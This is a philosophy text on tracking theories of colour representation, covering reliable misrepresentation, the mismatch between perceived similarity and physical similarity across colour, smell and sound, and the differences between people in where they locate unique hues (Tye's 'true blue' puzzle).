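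A theory that assigns contents to a whole system does better. Olo extends a scale of saturation that already includes ordinary greens, so it is more like a mark on the speedometer beyond the car's top speed than like the accidental spot at 10 miles per hour. The comparison is imperfect, because a speed the car cannot reach is still a possible speed. But it suggests that tracking theorists should say that tracking fixes the dimensions of colour, such as hue and saturation, and that the visual system can combine values that no object could have.

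### Could colour experience always be wrong?

If Chalmers and Pautz are right that nothing has the simple colours we experience, ordinary red is in the same position as olo. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that tracking theories wrongly rule this out. She argues only that a theory of representation should leave open whether colour experience is always mistaken, and does not try to show in that paper that it is.

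Her argument starts from a distinction in statistics. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it should. A college entrance test might reliably give the same students high scores and yet measure their parents' income. Mendelovici thinks that a mental representation could also be reliable without being accurate. On her 2016 definition, an organism's representation of a property P reliably misrepresents if and only if:

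- it represents P;
- whenever the organism uses it to attribute P to something, the attribution is false;
- these attributions reliably occur together with some type of state of affairs.

Hallucinations are different because they do not reliably occur in response to the same external things. Illusions do occur reliably, but in systems that are usually accurate.

On a tracking theory, a representation cannot misrepresent in the favourable conditions that fix its content, so errors occur only when something else has gone wrong. Yet a false colour experience might be as useful as a true one. If you always see your car as red, you can find it in a car park whether or not anything is red. If sugary things always taste sweet and many toxic things taste bitter, you can eat safely even if nothing has the sweetness or bitterness you taste.

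A theory based on evolutionary function can allow one odd kind of reliable misrepresentation. If our ancestors' world contained simple colours that later vanished, our states would still represent those colours while responding only to reflectances. But selection would then favour those states for tracking reflectances, and our descendants would come to represent reflectances accurately, so the theory cannot allow a useful error to persist across generations.

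Mendelovici gives two reasons for wanting such room. The first is that persistent error might explain some patterns of behaviour. A dictionary feels heavy, and we can use its heaviness to identify it in the dark, but we may also wrongly expect it to be hard to lift on the Moon. This may be because we represent heaviness as a property of the dictionary alone, while our senses track a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. The second is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. We know that we have experiences of redness and that these are useful to us. Combined with a tracking theory, this implies that some things are or were red, without anyone having to examine the things themselves.

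Marc Artiga defends teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by biological function. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014), he points out that these theories allow a great deal of systematic error. Cockroaches have hairs that detect fast-moving air, and the resulting neural signal represents a predator even if most gusts are harmless, because the occasional real predator explains why the mechanism evolved. Mendelovici therefore tightened her definition of reliable misrepresentation to require that every attribution be false. Artiga accepts that teleosemantics excludes lasting, useful error of that sort, but thinks this merely restates the theory's claim that a state represents whatever explains its selection.

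He also accepts the inference that colours exist. On his view, science has to discover what property our colour experiences represent, so nobody can reach this conclusion by reflection alone. If colour experiences had never tracked anything, they would not be representations, and so could not be misrepresentations.

Mendelovici answers that a theory can have unacceptable consequences even if they follow from it immediately. If a theory said that a person imagines something if and only if it is true, it would follow trivially that whatever you imagine is true, and we should reject the theory for that reason. She also denies that selection requires accuracy, since a representation can spread because it is useful. She argues that if colour experiences represented nothing, nobody could even think that there are no colours, because nobody would have a concept of what was missing. Finally, tracking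 theorists themselves object to theories on which our concept of a horse represents "horse or skinny cow on a dark night", so they must have some way of knowing what we represent before they decide which theory is right.

The last point is persuasive, but it does not settle the case of colour. Artiga can say that introspection shows that we represent redness, but not whether redness is a simple quality or a type of reflectance. If it is a type of reflectance, the existence of colours is no surprise, because everyone agrees that tomatoes have reflectances. Mendelovici's argument needs independent evidence that the redness we experience could not be a reflectance. Without that evidence, a tracking theorist can reject the excluded possibility just as a chemist rejects the possibility of water that is not H2O.

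### Representing what has no instances

Primitivists who think that nothing is perfectly red must explain how anyone represents redness, and why they represent it rather than some other simple quality, if no brain has ever had contact with it. They cannot appeal to evolutionary history, since no ancestor ever encountered a perfectly red thing. A counterfactual definition like Tye's does not obviously help either because, as Mendelovici remarks, there is little reason to think that states which evolved to respond to reflectances would respond to simple colours if objects had them.

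Chalmers replies that representing a property does not in general require instances of it. When one billiard ball hits another, we seem to see the first make the second move. Hume argued that nothing is there in the balls beyond one event regularly following another. Even if Hume was right and the world contains no causation, our experience represents the balls as causally connected. So perfect redness need not exist for us to represent it, but Chalmers admits that he has no full account of how we do so.

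The example has some force, but a follower of Hume could reply that we represent only regular succession, or that we just expect the second ball to move. Hume traced the idea of necessary connection to a feeling of expectation in the mind, which would make the idea a copy of something real. And even if the example shows that we can represent a property without instances, it doesn't explain what makes a brain state represent one such property rather than another. Tracking theories have some of the same difficulty with olo, since they too must explain how we experience a quality that no object could have. But they can construct olo from dimensions that tracking has already fixed. A primitivist has no such starting point and must treat red and olo alike, perhaps as the objects of a relation that has no further explanation.

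### Papineau's objection

Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, objects to every theory on which conscious character consists in representation. He accepts a naturalistic account of representation and agrees that experiences represent things, but he thinks they do so only contingently. In his view, the same conscious state could have represented something else or nothing, just as the marks that make up the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris" could have had a different meaning or none.

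The argument, in the form that Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, gives it, has three steps:

1. Having a conscious sensory property is a concrete fact with causes and effects.
2. Having a representational property is an abstract fact, which cannot be a cause or an effect.
3. So conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

Hallucination makes the second step plausible. If the hallucinating woman's experience consists in a relation to redness, that redness is not in the room or in her head, and it is hard to see how a relation to it could make her reach out her hand.

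Pautz rejects the second step for two reasons. First, many philosophers think that mental properties can be causes without being identical to physical ones, provided that physical facts determine them. If the woman's brain determines that she represents redness, then her representing it might likewise cause her to reach. Second, Pautz doubts that representation must involve abstract entities. We may be able to say that someone represents that something is round without supposing that she is related to an abstract entity, roundness.

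Papineau answers that tests for causation give nonsense if we apply them to the wrong kind of property, and that science has never found a cause that consists in a relation to an uninstantiated abstract entity. Physicists use numbers to pick out causes, but he thinks the causes themselves must be describable without numbers. He also does not see what representing could be if it did not involve a proposition, a property or a truth condition.

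Tracking theorists can use the comparison with numbers to reply that the woman's brain state makes her reach, and that we mention redness only to specify which physical things states of that type respond to. This reply replaces the relation to an abstract quality with concrete facts, but it leaves the worry about Swampman's arm, since facts about history or surroundings do not seem to move anyone's hand. A primitivist about the relation cannot make the same replacement, because on that view we cannot say in physical terms what it is to be aware of redness. The primitivist therefore needs Pautz's claim that physical facts can determine such a relation and thereby give it causal powers.

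Another response is to deny that the hallucinating woman is aware of any quality. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* defends this "Null View" on the principle that experience makes us aware of a quality only by presenting an instance of it. The principle avoids uninstantiated redness, but it makes the laboratory cases puzzling. The subjects who saw olo could compare it with teal and say how much white it needed, and it is hard to describe what they were comparing without mentioning a quality.

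Papineau's own view has a similar problem. Pautz argues that any correct account of what it is to experience a round orange moving to the right must mention roundness and movement to the right. Papineau denies this. He concedes that his denial goes against common sense, but replies that common sense is unreliable here. When you see a box behind an orange, for example, it does not seem obvious that one part of your experience is further away from you than another. But this example counts only against the idea that parts of an experience have the spatial properties we see, which representationalists do not hold. They claim only that the experience of the orange represents something round.

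## The mismatch between sensory similarity and physical similarity

Mendelovici's argument about persistent error needs independent evidence that the redness we experience is not a way of reflecting light. The best-known attempt to supply it starts from how colours resemble one another. Blue looks more like purple than like green. If colours are reflectance types, then the three reflectance types should resemble one another in the same order, and apparently they do not. C. L. Hardin brought this argument into the recent debate in 1988, and Davies (2014), in *The inscrutability of colour similarity*, notes that many philosophers consider it the greatest threat to the view that colours are reflectances. In full, it runs:

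1. Blue resembles purple more than it resembles green.
2. If blue, purple and green are reflectance types, then the blue reflectance type resembles the purple one more than it resembles the green one.
3. The blue reflectance type does not resemble the purple one more than it resembles the green one.
4. So blue, purple and green are not reflectance types.

The conditional premise relies on the principle that whatever is true of a thing under one name is true of it under another. If Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, so did Samuel Clemens. Hardly anyone denies that blue is more like purple than like green, so most of the dispute is about the reflectances.

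### A simpler complaint

Bourget and Mendelovici raise a different objection, which they call "the mismatch problem". An experience of red presumably tracks something like a disposition to reflect light of about 650 nanometres, but redness seems utterly unlike any such disposition. They think the same is true of the painfulness of pain, the sound of a harp and the feeling of heat.

This objection compares one quality with one physical property, whereas the structural argument compares the relations among several qualities with the relations among several physical properties. One comparison can find a match where the other doesn't. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is nothing like the feeling of heat, but the heights and the feelings might still have the same order.

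The usual reply, known as the phenomenal concepts strategy, is that we have two concepts of the same property. We get one concept of redness by seeing red things and the other by learning about reflectance. The two concepts work so differently that we cannot tell just by thinking that they pick out the same property, much as people once could not tell just by thinking that water was H2O. Similarly, Byrne and Hilbert (2020), in *Objectivist reductionism*, deny that we should expect an experience of yellow to reveal that yellowness is a reflectance.

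Bourget and Mendelovici doubt that the strategy works, and the comparison with water is imperfect. Chemists can explain why H2O is wet and transparent, but nobody has explained why a certain reflectance should look the way it does. Still, the strategy is a reasonable answer to the simple complaint, because things that seem different can be identical. It doesn't yet answer the structural argument, because if blue is a reflectance type, what it resembles doesn't depend on which concept we use to think about it.

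### How to compare two kinds of similarity

Blue is more like purple than like green, and this is one of many similarity relations among colours. *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* defines a perceptual space as a set of stimuli together with the similarity relations among them, and describes such spaces by their number of dimensions and their geometry. To build one, researchers might ask people how different the two colours in each of many pairs look, or which of two samples looks more like a third. A computer program then assigns each sample a point, so that the distances between points fit people's judgments as closely as possible. The hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. According to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, straight-line distances in CIELAB, a widely used colour space,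 measure perceived differences fairly accurately.

To compare this with a physical space, we need a way to measure the distance between two reflectances. Suppose we divide visible light into short, middle and long wavelengths. Suppose also that a purple surface reflects 40, 10 and 40 per cent of the light in these bands, a blue surface 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and a green surface 10, 30 and 10 per cent. These figures and those in the table are invented.

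| Pair (invented data) | How different they look, from 0 to 10 | Total difference across the three bands | Difference in the short band alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and blue | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Blue and green | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Purple and green | 6 | 80 | 30 |

The columns use different units, but only the order matters. Purple and blue look most alike, but blue and green are closest in total reflectance, which is a structural mismatch. The last column has the right order, but only because it leaves out most of the light. Whether there is a mismatch therefore depends on how we measure physical distance, and the argument depends on the claim that no reasonable measure gives the right order.

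Pautz makes this claim in *Experiences Are Representations* about real reflectance curves typical of purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf. Judging by how the curves look, he holds that "by any natural measure" the ball's reflectance is no more like the grapes' than like the leaf's, and that if anything it is more like the leaf's. The philosopher Epstein objected in 2022 that Pautz never specifies the measure, as Cosson (2026) reports in *Neural Dependence and Sensory–External Incongruence under Naïve Realism*. The objection is fair, since different measures can rank the similarities differently. However, a critic who wants to defend reflectances should also name a measure that works, preferably for colours in general.

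Cosson looks for physical structure that Pautz missed. Purple looks both reddish and bluish, but Pautz's three examples do not include red. Cosson models a typical purple reflectance by combining a red reflectance with a blue one, and gets similar results for orange, teal and lime. If this holds up, something in the surfaces corresponds to the difference between unique and binary hues.

But it does not follow that blue is physically closer to purple than to green. Suppose red and blue are 100 units apart on some physical scale and purple is exactly halfway between them, 50 units from each. If green is 30 units from blue, then blue is closer to green than to purple, even though purple is a perfect mixture of red and blue. Cosson acknowledges that the apparent similarity of blue and green reflectances may remain a problem, because blue and green are both unique hues, which people suppose to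 be as unlike as hues can be.

### Smell, pitch and loudness

A tracking theorist needs an account of every sense, and smell may provide the best example of a mismatch. Pautz compares citral, R-limonene and R-carvone. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, though people can tell them apart, while R-carvone smells of mint. But R-limonene and R-carvone each contain a ring of six carbon atoms with similar attachments, whereas citral is an open chain. So R-limonene smells more like citral but is chemically more like R-carvone. If smells were chemical types and resembled one another as those types do, R-limonene would smell more like R-carvone than like citral.

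Other smells show the same mismatch. Pautz points out in *Naïve Realism v Representationalism* that one form of carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway, although some other mirror-image molecules smell alike. Raising the concentration of a substance usually strengthens its smell, but occasionally changes it into a very different one. Pautz also quotes the smell researcher Mainland, who said in 2018 that no model could predict the quality of an odour from its chemistry.

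That statement is now out of date. Cosson reports that Epstein observes that machine-learning models can predict, though imperfectly, how odours will smell. Epstein takes this as a sign that researchers will find a complex chemical dimension that matches the similarities among smells. The models' success does show that the relationship between molecules and smells is regular enough to learn. But a model could learn that relationship even if it existed only because of how human noses and brains respond, so good predictions do not show that citral and R-limonene resemble each other apart from those responses.

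The mismatch is milder for pitch. According to Pautz, Stevens and colleagues argued in 1937 that pitch could not be frequency, because tones that seem equally spaced in pitch are not equally spaced in frequency. But higher frequencies generally give higher pitches, so only the sizes of the steps differ. A tracking theorist can say that steps in pitch correspond to some other function of frequency. Musicians already do something similar when they count every doubling of frequency as one octave.

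Loudness also grows out of step with its physical cause. A tone sounds about twice as loud when its intensity increases tenfold, which is an increase of 10 decibels. If loudness is proportional to intensity raised to the power *n*, then

2 = 10ⁿ, so n = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3.

A hundredfold increase in intensity therefore makes a tone only about four times as loud. Pautz asks why loudness should double with a tenfold increase in intensity rather than, say, a twentyfold one, if loudness were in the sound independently of any hearer. A tracking theorist might answer that loudness is simply intensity measured on a scale that already includes the exponent.

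That answer works for a single tone but not for sounds in general. If two equally strong tones are close in frequency, playing them together sounds only slightly louder than playing one of them. If their frequencies differ by more than a certain amount, called the critical band, their loudnesses add up. So loudness depends on how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies, and on a bandwidth that matters because of how we hear. One could define a physical property that takes all this into account, but it is hard to see why anyone who didn't already know about human hearing would pick it out. Still, pitch and loudness are less of a problem for a tracking theory than smell is, because the order of resemblance among smells doesn't match the order of physical similarity.

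### Does "resembles" keep its meaning?

Davies raises a doubt about the form of the argument. Suppose you find an unusually large mouse. You think "that mouse is big", and then, comparing it with animals generally, "that animal is not big". You would be wrong to conclude that the mouse is not the animal, because the standard for "big" has changed. Standards of resemblance change too. In an example Davies takes from W. V. Quine, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists classify it with the kangaroo. Similarly, even if blue is a reflectance type, it might be more like purple by everyday standards and more like green by the standards of optics.

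Davies thinks that defenders of the argument can answer the charge of ambiguity by considering one speaker on one occasion. When someone looking at the grapes, the ball and the leaf says that blue resembles purple more than green, "resembles" expresses some particular relation, and the statement is true only if the three colours stand in that relation. If the colours are reflectance types, then the reflectance types must stand in it too, whatever standards opticians use. The tracking theorist therefore has to say which physical relation it is.

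### Four hue magnitudes

Byrne and Hilbert's answer for colour is that experience represents surfaces as having proportions of four magnitudes: reddishness (R), yellowishness (Y), greenishness (G) and bluishness (B). They compare this with describing a rectangle by its height as a proportion of its height plus its width. An orange surface, for example, might look 60 per cent reddish and 40 per cent yellowish (R60/Y40). On this view, binary hues such as orange involve two of the magnitudes, while unique hues involve only one. Blue resembles purple more than green because blue and purple things all look bluish to some degree, whereas green things need not.

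They also sketch what the magnitudes could be physically. Imagine light with equal energy at every wavelength falling on a surface, and let L, M and S stand for how strongly the reflected light would stimulate each type of cone. In their simplified model,

- the surface is reddish if L is greater than M, and greenish if M is greater than L;
- it is yellowish if L + M is greater than S, and bluish if L + M is less than S.

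The larger the difference, the more of the magnitude the surface has. Byrne and Hilbert do not offer this as a definition, and they accept that the actual relation between cone responses and unique hues is more complicated. On their view, the magnitudes are reflectance types, and cones only help us specify them.

Pautz objects that sharing a magnitude cannot be all there is to resemblance. Every purple is both reddish and bluish, yet some purples are more alike than others. So the theory has to compare degrees as well. One rule he considers is that *x* resembles *y* more than *z* if there is some magnitude whose degree in *x* is closer to its degree in *y* than to its degree in *z*. He tests it on three shades:

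- *x* is an orange, R60/Y40;
- *y* is a purple, R63/B37;
- *z* is another orange, R70/Y30.

In reddishness, the orange *x* differs from the purple by 63 − 60 = 3 and from the other orange by 70 − 60 = 10. The rule therefore implies that *x* resembles the purple more than it resembles the other orange, which is absurd. In yellowishness, *x* differs from the purple by 40 − 0 = 40 and from the other orange by 40 − 30 = 10. Because the rule requires only one favourable magnitude, it also implies that *x* resembles the other orange more than the purple, and so it contradicts itself.

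A defender of hue magnitudes can do better by adding up the differences. The total is 3 + 40 + 37 = 80 between *x* and the purple, and 10 + 10 = 20 between the two oranges, so this rule correctly makes the oranges closer. But it also puts pure red 200 units from both pure yellow and pure green, though yellow lies between red and green on the hue circle. The defender can fix this by counting greenishness as negative reddishness and bluishness as negative yellowishness. Each hue is then a point on a plane, and we can measure straight-line distances. Red is about 141 units from yellow and 200 from green, while the orange *x* is about 14 units from the other orange and 77 from the purple. Pautz's example therefore refutes one formula but not the general idea of hue magnitudes.

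It is harder to say what the numbers measure. We can see that a purple ball is about as reddish as it is bluish. If each degree of reddishness or bluishness is just a large set of reflectances, Pautz asks, what could make a degree of one equal to a degree of the other? The cone model would supply common units, but these come from human cones, and Byrne and Hilbert do not want the cones to define the magnitudes. Hue is also only one part of colour, and the hue magnitudes do not help to explain some differences in how bright colours look. Pautz notes that reds look brighter than greens of the same luminance, which is a physical measure of light weighted by the eye's overall sensitivity, and that a yellow patch can look brighter than a white one of higher luminance.

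Sharp (2025), in *The Attractions of "Object Colors"*, suggests instead identifying colours with a different physical property, the disposition to reflect coarse-grained intensities of light, known in colorimetry as "object colours". He argues that structural mismatch is a problem only for theories that identify colours with sets of detailed reflectance curves. This seems promising, because the detailed curves contain a great deal of information that the eye discards. But colorimetrists normally choose their coarse measurements to suit human vision, so anyone who uses them to explain resemblance has to say why a comparison suited to our eyes should be the one that matters.

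### Why smell has no parallel reply

The reply about hue works, as far as it does, because there are only four unmixed hues and people can describe the others as mixtures of them. Nobody has found a similar short list of basic smells. One reason, according to Mainland (cited by Cosson), is that the huge number of possible odours makes it hard for researchers to tell whether the ones they have tested cover the whole range.

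A tracking theorist would explain nothing by proposing a magnitude of "citrusness", a set of chemical types that includes citral and R-limonene but not R-carvone. The only reason to group the first two is that they smell alike to us, and we could invent such a magnitude for any similarity that people reported. With hue, at least, people's ability to estimate proportions of red, yellow, green and blue gives some independent support for the list.

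Researchers might one day find a set of basic smells, which could be long because the nose has hundreds of types of receptor. For now, Pautz is right that a reply about colour alone does not solve the wider problem. Byrne and Hilbert accept that physicalism about colour largely stands or falls with physicalism about other sensible qualities.

### The islander's guess

Tracking theorists could also decline to look for a formula, as Davies recommends. Philosophers often imagine a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey, and who apparently cannot work out what red looks like. Many physicalists reply that red is still physical, and that she merely lacks a concept of it that comes from seeing it. Davies extends this reply to resemblance. He argues that the blue reflectance type does resemble the purple one more than the green one, in the relevant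 sense, but that we cannot tell this from their curves. He also argues that chemistry and biochemistry contain similarities that standard physical descriptions do not make evident.

This weakens the case for the third premise, since we can no longer reject the resemblance just because the curves do not show it. Pautz agrees that a physicalist need not be able to deduce colour similarities from physics, but he thinks a physicalist should at least be able to indicate what makes claims about them true. Someone who identifies pains with brain states can say, for example, that one pain is more intense than another because certain neurons are firing faster.

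He supports this demand with a thought experiment about an island where people see only black, white and grey and cannot smell. One of them, Larry, has acquired a general concept of one quality resembling another more than a third by comparing many greys, tastes and sounds. We tell him about some qualities he has never experienced and ask him to guess how they are related. He guesses that blue resembles purple more than green, and that the smell of R-limonene resembles that of citral more than that of mint.

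Larry's guess seems to be true, and not just on one interpretation. But if the qualities are reflectance types and chemical types, his guess is true only if "resembles" expresses a relation that orders both trios correctly. If we allow arbitrary relations, infinitely many do this, and infinitely many others put one or both trios in the wrong order. Larry has never encountered these reflectances or molecules. It's hard to see how his experience of greys, tastes and sounds could have determined that he means one of the relations that make his guess true.

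We can mean things that go beyond the examples we learned from. A child who has learned a few sums means addition, not some odd operation that gives the same results for small numbers but different ones for large numbers. A common explanation is that addition is more natural, so the child's word refers to it by default. Pautz argues that this explanation does not help in Larry's case, because none of the relations that fit Larry's guess is more natural than the others.

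That seems right if we consider only reflectances and molecules, but a tracking theorist can also say that similarity between qualities is relative to our receptors. Roughly, two qualities are similar if they affect the perceivers who detect them in similar ways. This relation is fairly natural and applies equally to tastes, colours and smells, so it is much easier to see how Larry could have referred to it. It also fits what Byrne and Hilbert say about metamers, since human vision already determines which reflectances we group as one colour. Larry does not need to have the relevant receptors himself, just as he does not need to be able to digest grass to guess that it is nutritious for cows.

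The word "receptors" is too narrow. The cones do not sort hues in any simple way, and the effects that best match perceived similarity seem to occur later, in the brain. The reply also makes the similarity depend on facts about us. It implies that if human brains had responded differently to the same surfaces, blue would have resembled green more than purple. Many people would say that blue would still have resembled purple more, and that we would have seen the ball as some other colour. A tracking theorist could say that "resembles" refers to the effects that qualities have on humans as we actually are, which keeps the similarity fixed even when we talk about creatures with other brains.

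The reply is a bigger problem for representationalism than for the bare claim that colours are reflectances. Representationalists want to explain what experiences are like by what they represent, and part of what it is like to see blue is that it is more like seeing purple than like seeing green. If the reflectances resemble each other in that order only because of how our brains react to them, our reactions explain something that the represented properties should explain. A tracking theorist can accept this and hold that our reactions determine how similar colours are but not which colours we see. This is plausible only if perceivers who react differently to the same reflectances still see the same colours.

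## Differences in colour experience between people and between species

When two people with normal vision react differently to the same surface, they sometimes seem to see different colours. If their experiences differ, representationalists have to say that those experiences represent the surface differently. A tracking theorist must then explain how both people can be right or, if only one is, what physical fact makes that person right.

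### Where people find pure green

The disagreement is easiest to measure by asking people to find a unique hue, such as the green with no trace of blue or yellow. Hansen's *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* (2016) reproduces Ned Block's tally of the choices made by 50 people with normal vision in one such experiment.

| Wavelength that looked pure green (nm) | 490 | 500 | 503 | 507 | 513 | 517 |
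|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Only 15 people chose the most popular wavelength, 503 nanometres, so most of the others would presumably have seen a little blue or yellow in that light.

The range across experiments is wider. Kuehni (2004), in *Variability in Unique Hue Selection*, compared ten experiments with nearly 600 observers. Citing Kuehni, Hansen gives ranges of 490 to 555 nanometres for unique green, 458 to 495 for unique blue and 544 to 594 for unique yellow. The green range overlaps the other two. *Locating the Unique Hues* describes the same overlap between green and blue within a single study, so a light can look pure green to one person with normal colour vision and pure blue to another.

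Differences in nanometres do not measure how large the differences look. Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster (2025), in *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, had people move a pointer around a circle of hues on a screen and averaged eight settings per person. Among the 19 people they analysed, the standard deviation was 5.9 degrees for pure blue, 6.5 for pure green and 16.1 for pure red. The average blue and the average green were about 80 degrees apart, so a typical person's green was off the average by about a twelfth of the distance to blue. The spread also looks modest with painted samples. Kuehni (2001), in *Determination of unique hues using munsell color chips*, had 40 people choose from Munsell chips, a standard set of coloured samples, and found a standard deviation of less than one step on a 40-step hue circle. But Wenyu, Minchen and Xiao (2020), in *Investigating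 unique hues at different chroma levels with a smaller hue angle*, suspect that using such large steps and showing all the chips at once make people seem more alike than they are.

Carelessness does not explain all of the variation. Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming*, tested 18 people and found that they differed from one another significantly more than each differed from one trial to the next. But some of the disagreement may be about what "pure" means. In Logvinenko and Geithner's *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, only 55 of 173 inexperienced observers picked exactly four chips as having a unique hue, and the rest picked between none and nine. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin, in *True Colors*, reply to this kind of worry that normal people also differ when they adjust a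 mixture of lights to match another light, a task that requires no colour words.

### What animals can tell apart

Differences between species are much larger. Birds have four types of colour cone, including one that responds to violet or ultraviolet light. We see purple when light stimulates our long- and short-wavelength cones much more than our medium-wavelength ones, which no single wavelength can do. Birds have more such combinations, such as ultraviolet with green. In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard and colleagues (2020) tested whether birds can distinguish these combinations from other colours. In a Colorado meadow, they placed lights of different colours beside two feeders, one with sugar water and one with plain water. They kept swapping the positions so that the birds could not rely on location. The hummingbirds learned to choose the colour that marked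 the sugar water, even when one light was green and the other was a mixture of green and ultraviolet, which look the same to us. When both lights were the same colour, the birds did no better than chance.

Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone, like people with the most common severe forms of red-green colour blindness. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso and colleagues (2009) used a virus to carry the gene for a human long-wavelength pigment into the retinas of adult males. The monkeys got juice for touching a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. About five months after the treatment, they could find patches of certain hues that they could not find before it, and they kept this ability for more than two years.

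If we assume that these animals are conscious of the colours they respond to, we can learn from the experiments which stimuli look different to them, but not how anything looks to them. The treated monkeys would touch the same patches whether they see a hue they had never seen before or see the blues and yellows they always saw, but in new places.

*Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* says that researchers can find out which lights look coloured and which look grey to a person with two cone types, but not which colours the person sees. Colour-blind people's words don't settle the question, because they learn to call grass "green" like everyone else. The best evidence comes from rare people with one normal eye and one colour-blind eye. They seem to see blue at about 470 nanometres and yellow at about 575 with both eyes, but researchers dispute those results.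 Frank Jackson imagined a man, Fred, who sees an extra hue. As Thompson (2012) explains in *novel colours*, Jackson argued that someone with all the physical information about Fred would still not know how the extra hue looks to him, and concluded that physicalism is false. Physicalists can reply, as they do about the scientist who has never seen red, that this person would lack only a concept.

Differences between species are not otherwise a problem for tracking theories. As Pautz points out, a tomato could have both the redness that we see and a second colour that only birds see, which depends partly on ultraviolet light. Humans and birds would each detect a real property of the tomato, so neither would be wrong.

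The monkeys are a slightly harder case for Dretske than for Tye. Tye's definition, in terms of what would now cause a state, applies to them straightforwardly. Dretske's depends on the state's function, and it is unclear what function these males' new responses have, because natural selection did not give them their third pigment. Dretske could point out that many female squirrel monkeys naturally have three types of cone, but then what a male sees would depend on what his female relatives' eyes evolved to do.

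### The puzzle of true blue

Differences between people pose the harder problem. Tye imagined John and Jane, who both pass the standard tests for colour vision, looking at the same blue Munsell chip in the same good light. The chip looks pure blue, or "true blue", to John and slightly greenish to Jane. Either both see its colour correctly, or only one does, or neither does.

Cohen and colleagues report that Tye rejected the answer that John and Jane are both right, because nothing can be both pure blue and greenish blue. He also rejected the answer that both are wrong, because surely some normal person in good light sees the chip as it is. That leaves only one of them wrong. Tye admitted that saying which one can seem arbitrary, and thought that we might never find out.

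### Could the chip have both colours?

Pluralists think that Tye dismissed the first answer too quickly. In *Colors and Reflectances*, Byrne and Hilbert (1997) defended it for a similar case involving green. If a colour is a large set of reflectances, two colours can overlap, and the chip's reflectance might belong to both pure blue and greenish blue. They compare this with the way every square is both a rectangle and a diamond. A square resting on one side looks like a rectangle, one standing on a corner looks like a diamond, and arguably no square clearly looks like both at once. Someone who had seen few shapes might therefore conclude that no diamond could be a rectangle. We may be making the same mistake if we think that nothing can be both pure blue and greenish blue because nothing looks both to one person at one time.

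Pautz finds this very counterintuitive but not contradictory. A tracking theorist has a better reason to accept it than the comparison with squares. One range of reflectances normally causes John's current brain state, and a different range normally causes Jane's. The chip's reflectance falls within both ranges. Each range is a physical property of the chip, so John and Jane can both be tracking something real.

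This works well as long as John and Jane look at the same chip. Suppose Jane picks out the chip that looks pure blue to her, which is a little closer to purple than the first. It is natural to think that she has the same experience of it that John had of the first chip, and Byrne and Hilbert make the corresponding assumption about green. If the two experiences are alike, representationalism requires them to have the same content. But John's state responds to a different range of reflectances from Jane's, so a tracking theory seems to give them different contents.

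A pluralist could say that pure blue is a larger set that includes both ranges. But then John's state would not covary with the property it represents, because Jane's chip is pure blue and does not put him into that state. On Tye's definition, his state would not represent pure blue. The pluralist could instead deny that John's pure blue looks exactly like Jane's. No behavioural test would refute this, but it implies that two people hardly ever have exactly the same colour experience, since their ranges would have to match exactly.

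Another worry is that the chip might have every colour if every possible perceiver counts. By 2003 Byrne and Hilbert had given up pluralism about disagreements between humans and held that the chip has at most one of the two shades.

### Could one of them be wrong?

Tye considered two explanations of how a normal person could be wrong. The first is that either John's or Jane's visual system is not working as evolution designed it to. Cohen and colleagues find it deeply implausible that whenever two normal people disagree about a colour, one of them has faulty vision. In Block's tally, at least 35 of the 50 people would be misperceiving pure green, wherever it really is. Tye also had doubts about this explanation, because a single object would not always have looked the same shade to our ancestors, who saw colours against many backgrounds and in many kinds of light.

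He preferred the explanation that evolution equipped us to detect broad colours such as blue but not exact shades such as pure blue. On this view, John and Jane are both right that the chip is blue, and one of them may also be right about the shade, but only by luck.

Cohen and colleagues object that people disagree about broad colours too. They cite a study by Malkoc and colleagues in which people sorted 34 hue samples into eight categories. Seven samples struck at least one person as blue, but 80 per cent of people agreed on only two of them, and none was classed as blue by everyone. More recently, *Ensemble percepts of colored targets among distractors are influenced by hue similarity* reported that individuals' boundaries between green and blue ranged from 155 to about 192 degrees on a hue circle. These studies test naming, which may be a poor guide to how things look. Simoncelli and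 colleagues found that, except for yellow, where people locate the pure hues is only weakly related to where they draw the boundaries between colour names. But the overlap between pure green and pure blue supports the objection more directly, since the people concerned disagree about whether a light is green at all.

Tye replies that someone who sees an orange surface as red has not made a mistake. If being orange is being both reddish and yellowish, that person notices the reddishness and misses the yellowishness. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007), in *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"*, answer that a person who misses the yellowishness does not reliably detect yellowishness or orange, although Tye's explanation requires normal people to detect such broad colours reliably. Tye's reply also requires that seeing a surface as pure red is merely failing to see any yellow in it. If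 the experience represents the surface as having no yellow, then it is mistaken.

Their other, more fundamental objection is that if evolution did not design us to detect exact shades, then there are no conditions in which our eyes detect them as they were designed to. A theory that defines content by such conditions gives no content to John's experience of pure blue, so it cannot explain how his experience differs from Jane's. Tye could reply that such states get implicit functions from a system that evolution selected as a whole. This would help if everyone's visual system connected states with reflectances by the same rule, but John and Jane's disagreement suggests that there is no single rule.

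*Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* concludes that anyone who believes in objective colours should say that pure hues do not exist. On this view, anyone who sees something as pure blue is wrong, including John when he sees the chip that way. Tracking theorists cannot easily say this, because they hold that an experience gets its content from the conditions in which it is accurate.

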